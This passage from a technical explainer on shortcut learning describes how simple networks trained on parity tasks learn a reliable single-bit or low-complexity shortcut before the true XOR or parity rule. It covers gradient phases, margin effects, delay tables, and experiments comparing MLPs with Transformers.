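This push doesn't depend on the weight's current size, but the push on the XOR part of the unit's weights is proportional to that part's size, as in Glasgow's analysis.

When d = 10,000, λ = 0.1, and a unit's output weight and input weight vector both have length 1, the weight from x₃ receives a push of 0.4. The XOR part starts at about 0.01, and its push is 0.4 times its size, or 0.004. The push on the weight from x₃ is a hundred times larger, and this ratio grows like √d.

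The early lead also reinforces itself. A larger weight from x₃ makes the unit's activation more useful for predicting the label, so the output weight grows. A larger output weight increases the gradient on the weight from x₃.

#### Three phases

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases Ia, Ib and II. In the table, η is the learning rate and θ is the length of each unit's starting weight vector. The phase lengths leave out constant factors.

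| Phase | Length in steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | in every unit, the weight from x₃ takes the sign of the output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | the weight from x₃ grows exponentially and comes to dominate the unit |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | its growth slows, and the XOR part stays small |

Phase Ia is necessary because the weight from x₃ starts with the wrong sign in about half of the units. Its initial size is only about 1/√d of the weight vector's length, so the push soon changes its sign. With the numbers above, this takes about 0.025/η steps, or 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

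By the end of phase Ib, the network's output equals x₃ on nearly all inputs. Relying on x₃ can't correct the remaining errors, so one might expect the network to start learning XOR at the beginning of phase II, which takes up most of the training.

#### How a large margin removes the gradient for XOR

The *margin* of an example is the network's output times the label, so it is positive when the network is right and large when it is confidently right. With the logistic loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^margin), so confidently correct examples contribute almost nothing.

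In phase II, the majority examples all have margins near some value m, and the minority examples have margins near −m. XOR gives the correct label in both groups, so both push the network towards XOR and their contributions add up. The two groups push the weight from x₃ in opposite directions, so those contributions subtract. For λ = 0.01, the totals are as follows.

| Margin m | Weight of a majority example | Weight of a minority example | Total for XOR | Difference for x₃ |
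|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

As the margin rises from 0 to 4.6, the total for XOR falls by a factor of 25. At a margin of 4.6, the minority examples have nearly full weight, but there are too few of them to prevent this drop.

Another reason a unit dominated by x₃ receives little push towards XOR is that it is active whenever x₃ has the right sign, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. The pushes on its XOR part therefore cancel, as they do in a unit dominated by noise bits.

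#### The theorem and its condition

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that x₃ still determines the output after about log d/η steps, which is as long as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. With high probability, accuracy is then close to 100% on the majority group and close to 0% on the minority group, and it approaches these limits as d grows. The result doesn't rule out that the network would learn XOR later in training.

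The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, as 1/√d does, so minority examples become vanishingly rare as d grows. No fixed λ meets this condition, however small it is, because 1/log d eventually falls below it.

The condition on λ comes from the last column of the table above. For large margins, the weight from x₃ keeps growing only while e^(−m) is larger than λ. The proof follows the margin until it reaches about log log d, where e^(−m) equals 1/log d. If λ were larger than that, the weight would stop growing before the margin reached that point and might shrink, and the argument that it keeps suppressing XOR would fail. The first two phases don't need the condition.

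#### When XOR appears late

For a fixed λ, the evidence comes mainly from simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks with d = 100 and ten hidden units on batches of 5,000 examples. With λ = 0.1, the weights from x₃ grew and then levelled off, and the XOR parts stayed small.

With larger λ, the weights from x₃ rose exponentially, peaked and then shrank. Several units learned XOR at around step 500. The units split into two groups, one with large XOR parts and small weights from x₃, and the other with small XOR parts and large weights from x₃. The XOR group was larger for larger λ, but the x₃ group never disappeared. In networks with 50 units, the average margin on the minority group began below zero, and for larger λ it eventually became positive. These networks ended up classifying both the majority and minority groups perfectly.

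The researchers also calculate how quickly XOR could grow in a simplified model with one representative unit. Without XOR, the weight from x₃ settles where the two groups' pushes on it cancel, which is at the margin log((1 − λ)/λ). The XOR part then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

The first factor is the total for XOR from the last row of the table. The second is the square of the unit's output weight, which amplifies the push. The table gives the rate for two values of λ. It also gives the number of steps, at the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, that XOR takes to grow from 0.001 to the size of the weight from x₃.

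| λ | 2λ(1 − λ) | log((1 − λ)/λ) | R | Steps for XOR to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 370 |

When the minority group is ten times as common, the network therefore learns XOR a little over four times as fast. The step counts exclude the time x₃ takes to reach its resting value.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this formula only for the simplified model, and they expect a proof for networks with many units to require new techniques. The model is also unreliable when the shortcut is weak. Its rate peaks at about 0.45 near λ = 0.18 and falls to zero at λ = 1/2, where x₃ carries no information, because the model ties the output weight to the weight from x₃. A real network learns XOR without any shortcut, so the formula is useful only where x₃ is a strong predictor.

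### Shortcuts that are themselves parities or staircases

A single bit is the easiest possible shortcut. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the shortcut's difficulty as well as its reliability. The true rule and the shortcut depended on separate groups of bits. Either both were parities or both were staircases, with each staircase made binary by checking whether the sum of its terms was at least zero. In the main experiments, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on fresh batches.

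They use λ for the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. Here λ still means the share on which the two disagree, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar.

#### How reliable a shortcut has to be

For parities, Qiu and colleagues extend the Fourier-gap calculation of Barak and colleagues to the first gradient. If ξₖ is the majority function's coefficient on k bits, the push on each group of bits exceeds the push on an irrelevant bit by

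shortcut on s bits: (1/2 − λ) × (ξ₍ₛ₋₁₎ − ξ₍ₛ₊₁₎)

true rule on c bits: 1/2 × (ξ₍c₋₁₎ − ξ₍c₊₁₎)

Suppose there are 31 bits, the true rule is a parity of four, and the shortcut is a parity of two. The difference in brackets then has a size of about 0.149 for the shortcut and 0.0055 for the true rule. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, its signal in the initial gradient is 22 times as strong as that of the true rule, which is always right. The two signals are equal when the shortcut is right only 52% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

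#### The delay

Once a network has learned the shortcut, the true rule's gradient is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without a shortcut. At the shortcut's resting margin, the total weight left for the true rule is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 at the start. LaBonte and Muthukumar later analysed this mechanism for XOR.

| The shortcut is right on | Gradient left for the true rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
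| 60% | 96% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |

The measured delays followed a similar pattern. Networks took about as long as usual to learn the true rule until the shortcut's reliability passed a threshold, and then took much longer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the threshold exists because the shortcut's gradient exceeds the true rule's only when the shortcut is reliable enough, and because units that have learned a very reliable shortcut are harder to redirect.

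Shortcuts with fewer bits delayed learning more, but even those almost as complex as the true rule slowed it noticeably. With unlimited data, the networks still learned the true rule perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. On limited training sets, slower learning led to worse final performance. Whether a network uses the shortcut or the rule can therefore depend on when training stops, at least when fresh examples keep arriving.

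#### Separate units and a shortcut that remains

In networks trained on parities of 4 and 10 bits, units ended up with large weights either on the shortcut's bits or on the true rule's bits. Almost all the units that had learned the shortcut kept it, and the units for the true rule came from those that hadn't concentrated on the shortcut. Units divided the same way on the staircases, so the separate groups in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations aren't specific to XOR beside a single bit.

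If the shortcut was highly reliable, probes could still read it long after the network had learned the true rule. At 60% reliability, it faded as the network came to rely on the rule. The loss partly explains this. Suppose the output is the sum of a part that follows the rule and a part that follows the shortcut. With λ = 0.1, the loss is minimized by a shortcut part of size 2.2 when the rule part is zero. As the rule part grows, this optimal size falls to about 1.1 and stays there. The shortcut part then no longer decides any answers, but it still makes the network more confident on the majority group.

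The separation also allows a simple repair. Qiu and colleagues froze the hidden layer and fitted new output weights on data where the shortcut was uninformative. This improved accuracy on the true rule, mainly by reducing the output weights of the shortcut units. The repair works only if the hidden layer already contains the rule. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, where neither linear nor nonlinear probes could recover XOR, refitting the output weights alone could not have restored it.

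#### When the phases overlap

On parity labels, the networks first relied on the shortcut and later learned the rule. Some correction methods depend on this order. They stop training a first network early, treat its errors as examples on which the shortcut fails, and give those examples more weight when training a second network.

With staircases, the networks learned parts of the shortcut and parts of the true rule at the same time, so their early errors identified the minority group poorly. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true minority groups as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The overlap stayed below 0.5, and giving the predicted examples more weight did not help. The order seen with parities therefore partly results from the large difference in difficulty between the shortcut and the rule.

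### Several noisy parities in two architectures

Paren compared how plain layered networks (MLPs) and Transformers handle such choices. Each feature is the parity of half the bits in its own block. A longer block makes the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

At the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It was also trained with a lower learning rate, and with weight decay and dropout, which the MLP didn't use. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some features and fail on others. Some of the differences in their results may therefore come from size or training rather than architecture.

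#### One feature at a time

With a single noisy parity, the Transformer coped better with label noise and the MLP with long blocks. The MLP often memorised the noisy training labels instead of finding the parity. More data helped the MLP learn longer parities but sometimes made the Transformer perform worse. The table gives the Transformer's accuracy on a noiseless parity with a block of 18 bits, after training for either 10,000 steps or a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set.

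| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Proportional steps: training | Proportional steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The Transformer memorised its training examples when given 2,400 of them and 10,000 steps. With 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit the training set in 10,000 steps but learned the rule completely in 100,000. Extra examples therefore slowed training without lowering the accuracy the model could eventually reach. Both schedules use 10,000 steps for 8,000 examples, so the gap between 76% and 71% in that row is probably variation between runs.

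Paren suggests that attention can find the relevant bits quickly but needs a clear gradient signal, and that the signal becomes noisier as the examples become more varied. No one has yet tested this by measuring the gradients.

#### Features in competition

When there were two features, one had a block of 8 bits and predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. The other had 6 to 12 bits, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case, although only the Transformer was trained for more steps on larger training sets. The early switch to the weaker predictor that Hermann and Lampinen found with 256 examples may therefore depend on the small training set.

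A harder test combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one strong feature that was always right. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right on about 68% of inputs, so any higher accuracy on new inputs requires the strong feature. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but they struggled to use the strong feature once its block had 10 or more bits. They had fitted the training set without using the strong feature's rule, as networks do before grokking.

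When the weak features had 2 bits each, the networks failed only at 14 bits. Shorter weak features make the shortcut easier but also leave fewer random bits in the input, so this result may not contradict the finding that easier shortcuts cause longer delays.

On fresh batches, where memorising is impossible, the MLP became more accurate in all these settings. The Transformer often did worse than with 8,000 examples, and it failed to learn the strong feature when its block was long. Paren attributes this to a stronger bias towards simple functions, which would also explain why the Transformer performs well despite noise.

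In the last experiment, there were five features, each more predictive but less available than the one before, so each was a shortcut for the next. No network came close to 100% accuracy on new inputs. With 8,000 examples, a small Transformer reached about 78%, far above the best MLP, but with much more data the MLPs overtook the Transformers.
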